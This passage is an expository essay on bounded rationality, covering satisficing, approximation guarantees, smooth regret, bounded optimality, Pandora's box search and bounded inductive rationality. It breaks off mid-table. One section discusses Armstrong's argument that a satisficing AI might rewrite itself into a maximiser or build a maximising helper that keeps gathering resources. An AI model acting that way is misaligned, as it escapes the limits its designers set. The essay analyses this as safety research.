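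The threshold in this example is a stopping rule, and the seller is still trying to maximise the expected price. Later theories add the cost of searching to the same kind of calculation. But Simon pointed out that the seller needs to know the probabilities of all future offers to calculate the threshold. A seller without that knowledge will probably start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

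Sometimes an agent cares only whether an outcome meets the threshold. A chess player who has found a forced mate gains nothing by finding another. If all satisfactory outcomes are equally good and all others equally bad, a satisficer that finds a satisfactory option has also maximised.

The two interpretations disagree when value keeps rising above the threshold and a better option takes no extra effort. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 17 has already found the pair A and B, worth 17, and the pair B and C, worth 18. If the threshold is only a stopping rule, the agent should take B and C, because settling for less would save no effort. If the threshold is a standard in its own right, either choice is right. The second interpretation is hard to defend for an agent whose stated objective is total value. It is easier to defend in ethics, where many people deny that morality requires them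 to do as much good as possible, and in cases where no best option exists.

### Pollock's case for accepting any improvement

Pollock also rejected the search for the best plan, but he did not replace it with a threshold. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Actions can interfere with one another or work together, so an agent must choose whole plans. Plans can interact in the same way, so it must judge each one together with the others it has adopted.
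2. Almost any plan of limited scope has a better competitor, because the agent can add steps to a rival plan.
3. Nobody can extend a plan that covers the rest of the agent's existence, but no real agent could construct one.
4. A theory of rational choice cannot require the impossible.
5. Rational choice therefore cannot consist of adopting only optimal plans.
6. The agent can still compare its master plan, which merges all its adopted plans, with a changed version by expected value.
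7. It should therefore make a change if and only if the change raises the master plan's expected value.

Pollock supports the first step with an example. An agent with a one-ton truck must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Taking both at once may damage the springs, but it is better than taking only the gold or only the silver. Making two trips is best, but the agent will miss this option if it compares only single trips.

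The fourth step appears in Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* (2003). It closely resembles the premise that Bales rejected when he defended utilitarianism, that a theory is correct only if agents can use it. Pollock allowed that someone could define rationality by what an ideal agent with unlimited computing power would do, but he did not see what use such a theory would have. He wanted to know how a real agent should decide. The step is therefore strong as a claim about decision procedures, but it does not affect the standard of correctness.

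The last step also needs more support than the earlier ones give it, because agents that can't be required to find the best plan might still be required to reach a threshold or a certain share of the best value. Pollock compared his rule with satisficing. A satisficer rejects a plan below its threshold even if the only alternative is to do nothing, and it keeps a plan above the threshold even after finding a better one. Pollock's agent adopts any plan that is better than nothing and replaces it when it finds a better one. His rule seems preferable while the agent is still planning, but the agent can't take back a plan it has already carried out, so an agent that has to act early may act on a very poor plan.

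A harder test is an agent stuck at a local optimum, an option that no small change improves even though a very different option is better. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 50 and delivering the silver is worth 40. Each trip reduces the total value by 5, and overloading the truck reduces it by another 15 on average. The agent plans to take both loads at once, which is worth 90 − 5 − 15 = 70. Replacing this plan with a trip for the gold alone would reduce the value to 45, and a trip for the silver alone would reduce it to 35. Adding another trip to the existing plan would reduce it to 65. Two separate trips would be worth 80, but to switch to them the agent must drop one plan and add two others in a single change.

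Pollock's rule allows this, because a change can delete and add any number of plans. But if every possible change counts, then whenever a better master plan exists, some change leads to it. An agent would therefore run out of worthwhile changes only when it had the optimal master plan, which Pollock did not expect any real agent to find. In practice the agent considers only the changes its candidate generator produces, and it can get stuck if these are too small. For example, the agent that funded A and B is stuck if it can only add or drop a project, but it reaches the best set if it can also replace A with C.

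Pollock tentatively suggested that the agent plan for one goal at a time, add each new plan to the master plan and repair any conflicts. This relies on his assumption that two plans together are normally worth the sum of their separate values, and that the agent can detect the exceptions. If most of the value comes from combinations, the agent could easily miss the change it needs.

The philosopher Adam Morton, reviewing Pollock's book *Thinking about Acting* (2006), observed that Pollock's agent calculates its smaller plans carefully but examines its overall direction much less, so it could make a "finely-calculated voyage" to a disaster that better navigation would have avoided. Morton accepted that any compromise for a limited agent has some such risk, but he complained that Pollock had not justified this particular one, because a combination of efficient procedures may not itself be efficient.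 The complaint seems fair. If the agent's estimates are correct, each change leaves it better off, but it doesn't learn how far it still is from the best option.

### A guaranteed share of the best value

Computer scientists often guarantee a limit on how far a method's result can fall short of the best option. For example, a method has an approximation ratio of 0.9 if its result is worth at least 90 per cent as much as the best option in every instance of the problem. Once the guarantee has been proved, users can rely on it without knowing the best option.

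Suppose a city has 10 cameras to install among 60 possible sites and wants to watch as many streets as possible. A greedy method picks the site that covers the most streets, then the site that adds the most new ones, and so on until it has chosen ten. This takes 555 evaluations, whereas checking every possible set of ten sites would take about 75 billion.

The greedy method may miss the best set. Suppose the city has two cameras. Site X covers six streets, site Y covers six others, and site Z covers four of X's streets and four of Y's. The greedy method picks Z first because it covers eight streets. Adding X or Y then brings the total to ten, but X and Y together cover twelve.

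Cameras have diminishing returns because adding a camera to a set never covers more new streets than adding it to only part of that set. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, when returns diminish in this way, the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best value. The proof also requires that adding an item never reduces the total value and that the empty set has a value of zero.

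The proof is short. Suppose the city has k cameras and the best choice covers V streets. At any stage, adding all k of the best cameras to those already chosen would bring the total to at least V. Because returns diminish, what these cameras would each add separately comes to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it. The greedy method picks the site that adds the most, so it closes at least that much too. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction (1 − 1/k) of the gap, and after k steps

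value of the greedy choice ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × V

For two cameras the guaranteed share is 75 per cent, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as the number of cameras grows. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no fast method can guarantee a constant share larger than 1 − 1/e for coverage problems of this kind, unless every question in NP has a fast method.

A similar rule can have no guarantee when costs differ. Suppose an agent with a budget of 10 can fund a project that costs 1 and is worth 2, or one that costs 10 and is worth 10. If it ranks projects by value per unit of cost, it funds the small one first and can no longer afford the large one, so it gets 2 instead of 10. A larger budget can make the result proportionally worse. The agent can guarantee at least half the best possible value by comparing the set chosen by ranking with the most valuable single project that fits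 the budget, and taking the better of the two. More elaborate methods for the knapsack problem can guarantee any share below 100 per cent, but they take longer as the share rises.

Some problems allow no useful ratio. One example is finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. Unless every problem in NP has a fast method, no fast method can guarantee finding such a group even a hundredth as large as the largest one.

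A ratio also needs a meaningful zero, which expected utility usually lacks. In Feldman's example of Dr. Jill, the best treatment is worth 75 and doing nothing is worth −50. Adding 1,000 to every utility leaves the ranking of her options unchanged, but doing nothing is now worth 950 out of a possible 1,075, or 88 per cent of the best. A guarantee of 88 per cent would then allow her to leave the patient untreated. Ratios make sense for quantities such as distance, money or number of streets, but the missing share may still matter most to the agent.

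### A place near the top of the ranking

An agent can also aim for an option that ranks high among all the options, such as one in the top 5 per cent. Ordinal optimisation, which the engineer Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses targets of this kind. It relies on the fact that an agent can often tell which of two options is better long before it can accurately estimate how good either is.

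An agent can reach such a target by drawing options at random and keeping the best. If it wants an option in the top fraction q, each draw misses with probability 1 − q. All n independent draws miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an agent draws 59 options at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 5 per cent is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95 per cent. This chance does not depend on the number of options, so 59 draws are enough for a thousand options or for 10⁹⁰. To be 95 per cent confident of drawing an option from the top fraction q, the agent needs about 3/q draws, or about three million for the top millionth.

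The agent must be able to draw options from the whole set with known probabilities, and its evaluator must be accurate enough to identify the best option in the sample.

An option in the top 5 per cent may still be far worse than the best, because the target concerns rank, not value. If only one combination in a million opens a safe, nearly every combination in the top 5 per cent will not open it.

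Problems without such a needle can have the same difficulty. Suppose a plan consists of 60 yes-or-no decisions and its value is the number that are right. A random plan gets 30 right on average, a plan in the top 5 per cent may get only 36, and one in the top millionth may get only 48. An agent that draws whole plans at random needs about three million draws to be confident of getting 48 right, while an agent that could test each decision separately would get all 60 right after at most 60 tests. Random drawing is therefore most useful when good options are common or when the agent knows nothing about the structure of the problem. Quantilizers also use a top fraction of the options, but choose from it at random to limit the harm from a faulty evaluator.

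### Smoothed regret

A similar standard exists for agents that learn from repeated choices. In a contextual bandit problem, an agent receives some information in each round, chooses an action and sees only the loss from that action. For example, a website that recommends articles can record whether a visitor clicked on the article it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on another. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the agent's total loss minus the total loss it would have had if it had taken the best action in every round.

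Matching the best action is a hopeless standard if there are very many actions and only one is good, since the agent may have to try almost all of them to find it. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) proposed comparing the agent with choices spread over many actions instead. This gives a guarantee without assuming that similar actions have similar losses.

Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, made the comparison more demanding. They start with a base distribution over the actions, such as one that makes them all equally likely, and a number h between 0 and 1. The agent competes with the best distribution that makes no action more than 1/h times as likely as the base distribution does. If the actions are equally likely in the base distribution, the comparison is roughly with the average loss of the best fraction h of them. The smooth regret over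 T rounds is

E[Σ (f(xₜ, aₜ) − Smoothₕ(xₜ))]

where xₜ is the information in round t, aₜ the agent's action, f the expected loss, and Smoothₕ(xₜ) the lowest expected loss that any allowed distribution achieves.

Suppose one of 1,000 actions has a loss of 0 and the others have a loss of 1. With h = 0.01, no action may have a probability above 0.1, so the best allowed distribution has an expected loss of 0.9. An agent that chooses at random has an expected loss of 0.999, which is about 0.1 per round worse than this distribution but almost 1 worse than the best action. If h is 1/1,000, the distribution can put all its probability on the best action, and smooth regret becomes ordinary regret.

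Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm, SmoothIGW, learns to predict losses. In each round it finds the action with the lowest predicted loss and draws another action at random from the base distribution. It then takes the random action with probability 1 / (1 + hγ × gap), where gap is the difference between the two predicted losses and γ controls how much the algorithm explores. If hγ is 10, for example, the algorithm takes the random action half the time when its predicted loss is 0.1 higher, and a tenth of the time when it is 0.9 higher.

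The total regret grows roughly as √(T/h), multiplied by a factor for how hard the losses are to learn. In this bound, 1/h takes the place of the number of actions, so an h of 0.01 makes the learning problem about as hard as one with 100 actions. An earlier algorithm, from *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2020), had a bound that grows as T to the power 2/3. If the other factors are ignored, this is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the square root.

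The average loss of the best fraction h of actions is never higher than the loss of the worst action in that fraction. A guarantee for smooth regret therefore also covers a target such as "do as well as the top 1 per cent", although the agent can still miss a rare excellent action. The guarantee requires that the prediction method can represent the true losses and that the algorithm can find the action with the lowest predicted loss in every round. When the actions are sets of projects, finding that action may be as hard as the knapsack problem. Using smooth regret as the standard reduces the number of trials the agent needs to learn, but it does not always reduce the amount of computation.

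### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an agent may not remain a satisficer if it can change its own program, so any safety gained from stopping once it has enough may not last. His satisficer aims for a certain level of expected utility. All else equal, becoming a maximiser gives it at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer, because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. Instead of following a complicated plan to reach its target, the satisficer could turn itself into a maximiser, which would then reach the target. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite itself.

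The argument shows that a satisficer would often accept becoming a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the post's title. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer has no preference among options that reach its target. Armstrong accepted this but replied that remaining a satisficer might not reach the target, while becoming a maximiser would.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite herself as a maximiser to meet her target. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to enter a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10) / 2 = 9.

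Sally could avoid this if she chose a whole policy before the toss and then kept to it. The policy "refuse the 9 and take the 10" meets her target, so she would not need to change her program. But in this game she would then act exactly like a maximiser. She would differ from a maximiser only when several policies reach her target.

Another reply is to put the limit into the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing and Sally has no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, and the cap also removes this strange behaviour. But an agent with a capped utility function is still a maximiser. As Armstrong noted, it might keep counting its paperclips to become ever more certain that it has enough. Lowering the utility of any excess would give the agent a reason to avoid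 becoming a maximiser of paperclips, but the agent would still maximise the new function.

Requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target in future does not work well either. Armstrong suggested that such an agent might blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, because its expected utility could not fall without new information.

The problem can arise even if the agent does not change itself. One commenter thought the real danger was that a satisficer would build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper might keep gathering them after the satisficer had enough. The satisficer's target gives it no reason to prevent this unless the target also covers what the helper does afterwards.

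These arguments are weaker for an agent with limited computing power, since it can't turn itself into something that always finds the best decision. At most it can build an agent that searches harder, and that agent may waste time or make mistakes. The arguments also don't apply if the options are fixed, as when an agent can only choose which of four projects to fund. They do apply when the agent can build other agents or rewrite itself and any such step would meet its target. Its behaviour then depends on which acceptable option its candidate generator produces first.

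## Judging the procedure instead of the single act

A threshold or a guaranteed share of the best value lowers the standard for the chosen option. An engineer can instead require the best program for making choices, rather than the best choice every time. Suppose an agent will face thousands of different budgets and lists of projects, and ranking projects by value per unit of cost collects more value in total than any other program its machine could run. Ranking is then the right program for the agent, even though it picks the wrong set from the four projects.

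### From the best act to the best program

The statistician I. J. Good moved towards this view in 1971. He called ordinary maximisation of expected utility type I rationality, and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote this definition but think it leaves out part of the cost. They distinguish four properties that a designer might want an agent to have.

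A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. No real machine can do this outside trivial problems, because it would have to work out the best action instantly.

An agent with calculative rationality eventually finds the action that was right when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end has this property, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game clock allows.

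Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality as metalevel rationality. For each decision, the agent carries out the sequence of computations that leads to the best result, taking into account the time they use. A chess program would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it could find before its time ran out. But working out which positions to examine is also a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move, and the definition leaves out the time it takes.

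A program has bounded optimality if it does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run. Let M be the machine, E the environments the agent may meet, each with a probability, and V the expected utility of what then happens. The definitions of perfect rationality and bounded optimality differ in what they maximise over:

perfect rationality: argmax V(f, E), over all rules f from observations to actions

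bounded optimality: argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

V depends on what actually happens, so a program that finds a brilliant move after its time has run out gets no credit for it. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. At least one of them would score best at chess under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which.

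Here the designer uses the objective to judge programs. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, and the program need not represent it. Like the better of Hooker's two procedures, a bounded-optimal program can therefore make choices that are wrong when judged as single acts.

The best program depends on the machine and the situations it will meet, as an example from Russell and Subramanian shows. An agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. If the agent must act after exactly 8 seconds, it should run only the 7-second procedure. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.5 ×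 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the agent has at least the cruder result after 2 seconds. Running the 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian applied this to a simulated machine that sorts letters by reading their postcodes. The machine must finish with each letter before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable moment. They had 40 neural networks, and the slower ones read more accurately. About a trillion (2⁴⁰) sequences of networks are worth considering, but filling in a table like the one for the knapsack problem finds the best in about 1.3 million steps. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

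These results assume that the designer knows how good each procedure is. If the designer has to learn this from examples, small errors make the resulting program only slightly worse. Suppose each learned procedure is at most 0.01 worse than the best one with the same running time, and the designer's estimate of its quality is within 0.02 of the truth. The resulting program is then at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.05 worse than the bounded-optimal one.

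### What a constant factor in speed buys

It is hard to prove that a complicated program is strictly bounded-optimal, because saving a single instruction might improve it. Computer scientists avoid a similar difficulty by ignoring constant factors when they compare running times. Russell and Subramanian relax bounded optimality in the same way. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times as fast. The program l has asymptotic bounded optimality if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n > n₀,

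V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Once the environments are complex enough, l running on a machine k times as fast therefore does at least as well, in its worst case, as any other program on the original machine. The same k has to work for every other program and every level of complexity. A program fails the test if it falls further behind as problems grow and no fixed increase in speed would let it catch up.

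The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program k times as long. These programs control when they stop, and they give up some quality to save time, so nobody can simply run them for longer.

Allowing for a constant factor in machine speed makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of deadline. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the best result so far. The time limits up to 8 seconds add up to 15, so a machine four times as fast gets through them in less than 4 seconds. In general, whenever the deadline falls, the faster machine has already finished a procedure designed for at least that much time on the original machine, so the designer doesn't need to know when deadlines are likely to fall.

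The agent still needs a way to decide when to stop. Russell and Subramanian's universal program needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a quality level at which it may stop.

The definition may be too generous for someone who has to use the program. It allows any fixed k, so a program that needs a machine a million times as fast still qualifies. Russell and Subramanian accept that an enormous k would make the property uninteresting. The relaxed standard helps researchers find sound designs, but a user with only the original machine may get much worse results than the best program for that machine would give.

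### When another computation is worth its cost

While the agent is running, it has to decide whether to keep thinking. The value of a computation is what the agent expects to gain from a better choice, minus the cost of the time:

value of a computation = E[value of the option chosen afterwards] − value of the option chosen now − cost of time

Suppose an agent can take an option worth 17 and estimates that another is worth 16. Finding out the other option's exact value would take time worth 1. If the true value is equally likely to be 12 or 20, the agent will switch half the time, and the computation is worth (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 17) − 17 − 1 = 0.5. If the true value is either 15 or 17, the agent can't gain by switching, so the computation is worth −1. The estimate is 16 in both cases, but a computation is useful only if its result could change the choice.

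An agent that evaluates computations one at a time can stop too early. Suppose one option is worth 17 and another is worth 8, plus 6 for each of two favourable conditions, which hold independently with probability 0.5 each. Each check of a condition subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the agent checks one condition and finds that it holds, the second option's expected value rises only to 17, which matches the first option. A single check is therefore worth −0.2, and an agent that looks only one computation ahead would not make it. But if both conditions hold, the second option is worth 20. An agent that checks the first condition, and checks the second only if the first holds, gains 0.25 × 3 − 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 on average.

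Metalevel rationality has the same problem. Looking further ahead means comparing whole plans for thinking, and the number of these grows as fast as the number of plans for acting.

### Weitzman's search rule

The economist Martin Weitzman found a large class of search problems in which the agent can avoid comparing these plans. In Weitzman (1979), *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, a searcher called Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. She knows how likely each prize is in each box, but must pay to open a box and see what it contains. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found. If there is no delay before she sees the contents, each box has an index z that solves

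cost of opening = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where X is the prize. If Pandora already had a prize worth z, she would gain nothing on average by opening this one box. Weitzman proved that she should always open the box with the highest index next, and stop when her best prize exceeds the index of every closed box.

Suppose box 1 costs 10 to open and contains 100 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Its index solves 10 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z = 80. Box 2 costs 5 and contains 200 with probability 0.1, so 5 = 0.1 × (200 − z) and z = 150. Box 1 is much better on its own, since it yields 40 on average after its cost and box 2 yields only 15. But Pandora should open box 2 first:

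box 2 first: −5 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × (−10 + 0.5 × 100) = 51

box 1 first: −10 + 0.5 × (−5 + 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100) + 0.5 × (−5 + 0.1 × 200) = 50

If she opens box 1 first, it is worth opening box 2 whatever she finds, so she always pays for both. If she opens box 2 first, she finds 200 one time in ten and saves the cost of box 1, which is where the extra 1 comes from.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that also confirms the 51. Suppose that opening boxes is free but no prize can exceed its box's index, so box 1 contains 80 or nothing and box 2 contains 150 or nothing. The best prize is then worth 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 51 on average. By definition, the cost of opening a box equals the average amount by which its prize exceeds the index, so Pandora loses as much on average by paying the cost as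 she would by giving up that excess. She therefore can't do better than 51, and she does worse if she opens a box, finds a prize above its index and doesn't take it, which Weitzman's rule never leads her to do.

There are about 10⁸² orders in which to open 60 boxes, but the rule needs only 60 indices. Each index depends on one box alone, so the searcher can add or remove a box without recalculating the others. The rule also favours uncertain options, because a box's index depends only on the prizes above that index. Lowering the prizes below the index does not change the order of search, provided the box is still worth opening.

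Choosing the right order may not matter much. In Weitzman's own example, a company can develop two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha costs less, takes less time and has a higher expected reward. The company should still develop omega first, but this raises the expected value only to 56.3, from 55.9 if it starts with alpha.

An agent can treat each unexamined plan as a closed box that takes careful evaluation to open. The rule then requires the plans' values to be independent, but plans often share steps, so a fault in one is evidence about others. For boxes with correlated prizes, Beyhaghi and Cai report a proof by Chawla and colleagues that no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed share of what the best predetermined order of search would yield.

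The rule can also fail if the agent may take an option without examining it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that both the order of search and the stopping rule can then change. Suppose Pandora has found nothing in box 2. Opening box 1 would yield 40 on average, but taking it unopened would yield 50. Allowing her to do so raises the value of the whole search from 51 to 60. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, finding the best policy for this version is NP-hard, although efficient methods can approximate it as closely as the user likes. Real agents often act on unexamined options, so Weitzman's result covers fewer cases than it first seems to.

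### Charging for information

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe the limits on an agent without modelling its individual computations. Their agent starts with a prior q(a), the probability with which it would choose each option a if it did not deliberate. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p(a), and the agent pays for the change. It maximises

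Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/b) Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The first sum is expected utility, and the second measures how far p departs from q. It is zero if they are the same and grows as the agent concentrates on options that were unlikely under q. The number b sets the price, which is low when b is large. The best probabilities are

p(a) = q(a) exp(bU(a)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes them add up to 1. If b is 0, the agent follows its prior. As b grows, it approaches an agent that always takes the best option, provided the prior gives that option some chance.

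Suppose one of 1,000 options is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, and the prior makes them all equally likely. The agent chooses the best option about half the time with b = 6.9 and about 96 per cent of the time with b = 10.

An agent can choose with these probabilities without listing its options. It draws an option at random from q and accepts it with probability exp(b(U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. With b = 6.9, the agent in the example needs about 500 draws on average. It would need the same number if there were a million options and a thousand of them were worth 1, because the average number of draws depends on how common good options are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million options whose utilities ranged from 0 to 1, with low values more common than high ones. With b = 10, their formula gives an average utility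 of about 0.89 after about 19 draws.

The formula describes well an agent that has habits and limited capacity, and that usually but not always chooses better options. The process resembles satisficing, except that the agent accepts or rejects each option partly by chance. Prior knowledge saves effort, because the agent finds a good option quickly if q already puts most of its probability on good ones.

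But the penalty measures information rather than computation. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a very distant binary digit of π is 0 or 1. Moving from even odds to the right answer takes one bit of information, and the formula applies the same penalty whether the agent can look the digit up or would need longer than its lifetime to calculate it. The model also has no separate term for the work of evaluating an option or constructing q, and it represents every limit on the agent with the single number b.

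Ortega and colleagues derive the charge from a search model in which it grows with the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Going from 10 draws to 20 therefore adds as much to the charge as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If the charge were proportional to time, the second increase would add a thousand times as much as the first.

### The regress

An agent that can't list its options can't list its procedures either, and there may be far more procedures than options. Choosing the best procedure therefore looks like a harder version of the original problem. Ortega and colleagues explain the difficulty using an agent that finds it too demanding to maximise U and so maximises U − C instead, where C is a penalty for the effort of evaluating each option. But U − C is another objective, and maximising it also takes effort. If the agent subtracts a penalty for that effort too, it gets a third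 objective, and so on without end.

Bales's reply preserves bounded optimality as a standard, since a program can be the best for a machine even if nobody chose it by comparing programs. But the reply doesn't give the agent a way to decide what to do.

Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of program to a designer, who can make it once and use the result many times. If a designer spends 1,000 hours finding a procedure that saves one minute per decision, the time saved equals the time spent after 60,000 decisions. But the designer also has limited time and faces an even larger set of options, so relying on a designer is convincing only if the program will be used many times or the problem has structure the designer can exploit. The letter sorter and Weitzman's boxes have such structure, which makes the best procedure easy enough to find that the search is clearly worthwhile.

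Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot fully take account of its own resources for deliberation. In their model, the agent simply keeps improving its answer until something interrupts it, without knowing when that will be. An outside observer can describe the result as a compromise between utility and the resources used in thinking, although the agent never calculated that compromise. This ends the regress but leaves open which method of improvement the agent should use.

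An agent can also stop the regress with a simple rule, such as a limit on how many moves ahead a chess program looks. Russell and Subramanian report that such rules have been useful in practice, but they see no reason to think the approximations are optimal. Because of the regress, no agent can justify every level of its procedure by optimisation before it acts. The procedure may still be good, and an agent that faces many decisions can learn from experience how good it is.

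### Learning whose promises to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use such experience to define rationality for a limited agent. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round t it chooses one of finitely many options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

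The agent has a list of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. A hypothesis can be any method of choosing and predicting that runs within some limit on computing time. The agent must meet two conditions to count as rational.

1. It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average of its estimates minus its actual rewards must have a limit of zero or less.
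2. It must have a good reason for rejecting a hypothesis. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must also follow the recommendation in infinitely many test rounds, and the record from those rounds must show that the promises were too high.

The record after T rounds is

Σ (rₜ − promiseₜ), over the test rounds up to T

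and it must fall without limit as the rejections continue. The agent does not need to test a hypothesis that promises no more than the agent already expects. It can't protect itself with low estimates, because then more hypotheses would promise more than it expects, and it would have to test them.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take either a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π, with a different digit each round. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then choose, which may be impossible in practice. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed option and promises 0.6. That promise is always met, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, and the agent's estimates must eventually stay at 0.6 or above. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to receive at least 0.6 on average. If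 it can't predict the digits better than chance, it can only do this by taking the guaranteed option in nearly every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a limited agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the lower of its promised reward and its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate. It then deducts the bid from the winner's account and adds the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.8 and earns 0.3 loses 0.5, and one that often promises too much runs out of money. To give every hypothesis further chances, the agent also pays a small allowance into each account. The allowances to each hypothesis add up to infinity over time, while the average amount paid out per round shrinks to zero.

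The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, so its average overestimation also shrinks to zero. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, the hypothesis must have lost so much of its allowance in test rounds that it can't bid what it promises. The agent relies entirely on each hypothesis's record in these tests and doesn't require proof of any promise.

They also prove several results about agents that meet the two conditions:

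- If the hypotheses run within a given time limit, the auction needs only slightly more time, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent can't manage within the same limit, because a hypothesis could then predict the agent's choice and promise a reward of 1 for a different option, and the agent would never test it.
- If the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees a certain reward in each round, its average reward will in the long run be at least that high.
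- The same holds for the average reward of an option with random payoffs, or with payoffs that only look random to an agent with limited computing power, provided this average is easy to calculate.

The conditions also work where the environment predicts the agent's choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always see a higher reward for the option it was not going to choose. A rational agent in the sense of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 for that option is always right. The agent's regret stays at 0.5 per round, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not count this against it, because switching would have given it nothing.

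These guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent can choose badly for the first billion rounds and still meet both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues say their agent need not bet sensibly on digits of π from the start. They contrast this with bounded optimality, which applies to an agent's whole performance but is hard to achieve in general.

How long the limit takes to reach depends on the size of the allowance. One suggested allowance pays hypothesis number i 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the tenth hypothesis never wins an auction, it will need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to bid 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n × i²) also meets the requirements and reduces this to about 660 rounds. But the larger allowance also lets bad hypotheses win more often, and its guarantee against overestimation is weaker. After 660 rounds it allows an average error of about 0.12, compared with about 0.02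 for the smaller allowance.

The conditions also leave much of the agent's behaviour open. When two such agents play a game, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee with a fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents can learn to cooperate in this game, but they can also end up with barely more than they would get if both always defected.

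The theory treats each round as a separate problem in which the agent tries to maximise only its current reward. The agent has to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent expects, and it can do this only by following the hypothesis's recommendations. This is a reasonable way to learn about bets on digits of π, where the agent loses at most 1 on a failed test and the next round brings a new bet. But if an agent could destroy itself or lose all its money, a single test may do damage that no later round can repair, and neither condition forbids such a test.

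## How candidates are found in a very large option set

The auction that Oesterheld and colleagues describe chooses among recommendations that each hypothesis must first generate, and Weitzman's rule starts with a given set of boxes. Neither method can choose an option that is missing from its candidates, just as the agent with four projects could not choose B and C when its ranking skipped them. An agent can find good candidates by using the structure of the problem, or by using earlier problems to learn where good options tend to be.

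### Building the best whole from its parts

Suppose a robot must cross a building from the top left room to the bottom right room and can move only right or down. Each entry below gives the minutes it takes to enter a room and, in brackets, the fewest minutes the robot needs to get from there to the bottom right room.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start (8) | 1 (9) | 5 (5) |
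| Row 2 | 2 (6) | 6 (3) | 4 (1) |
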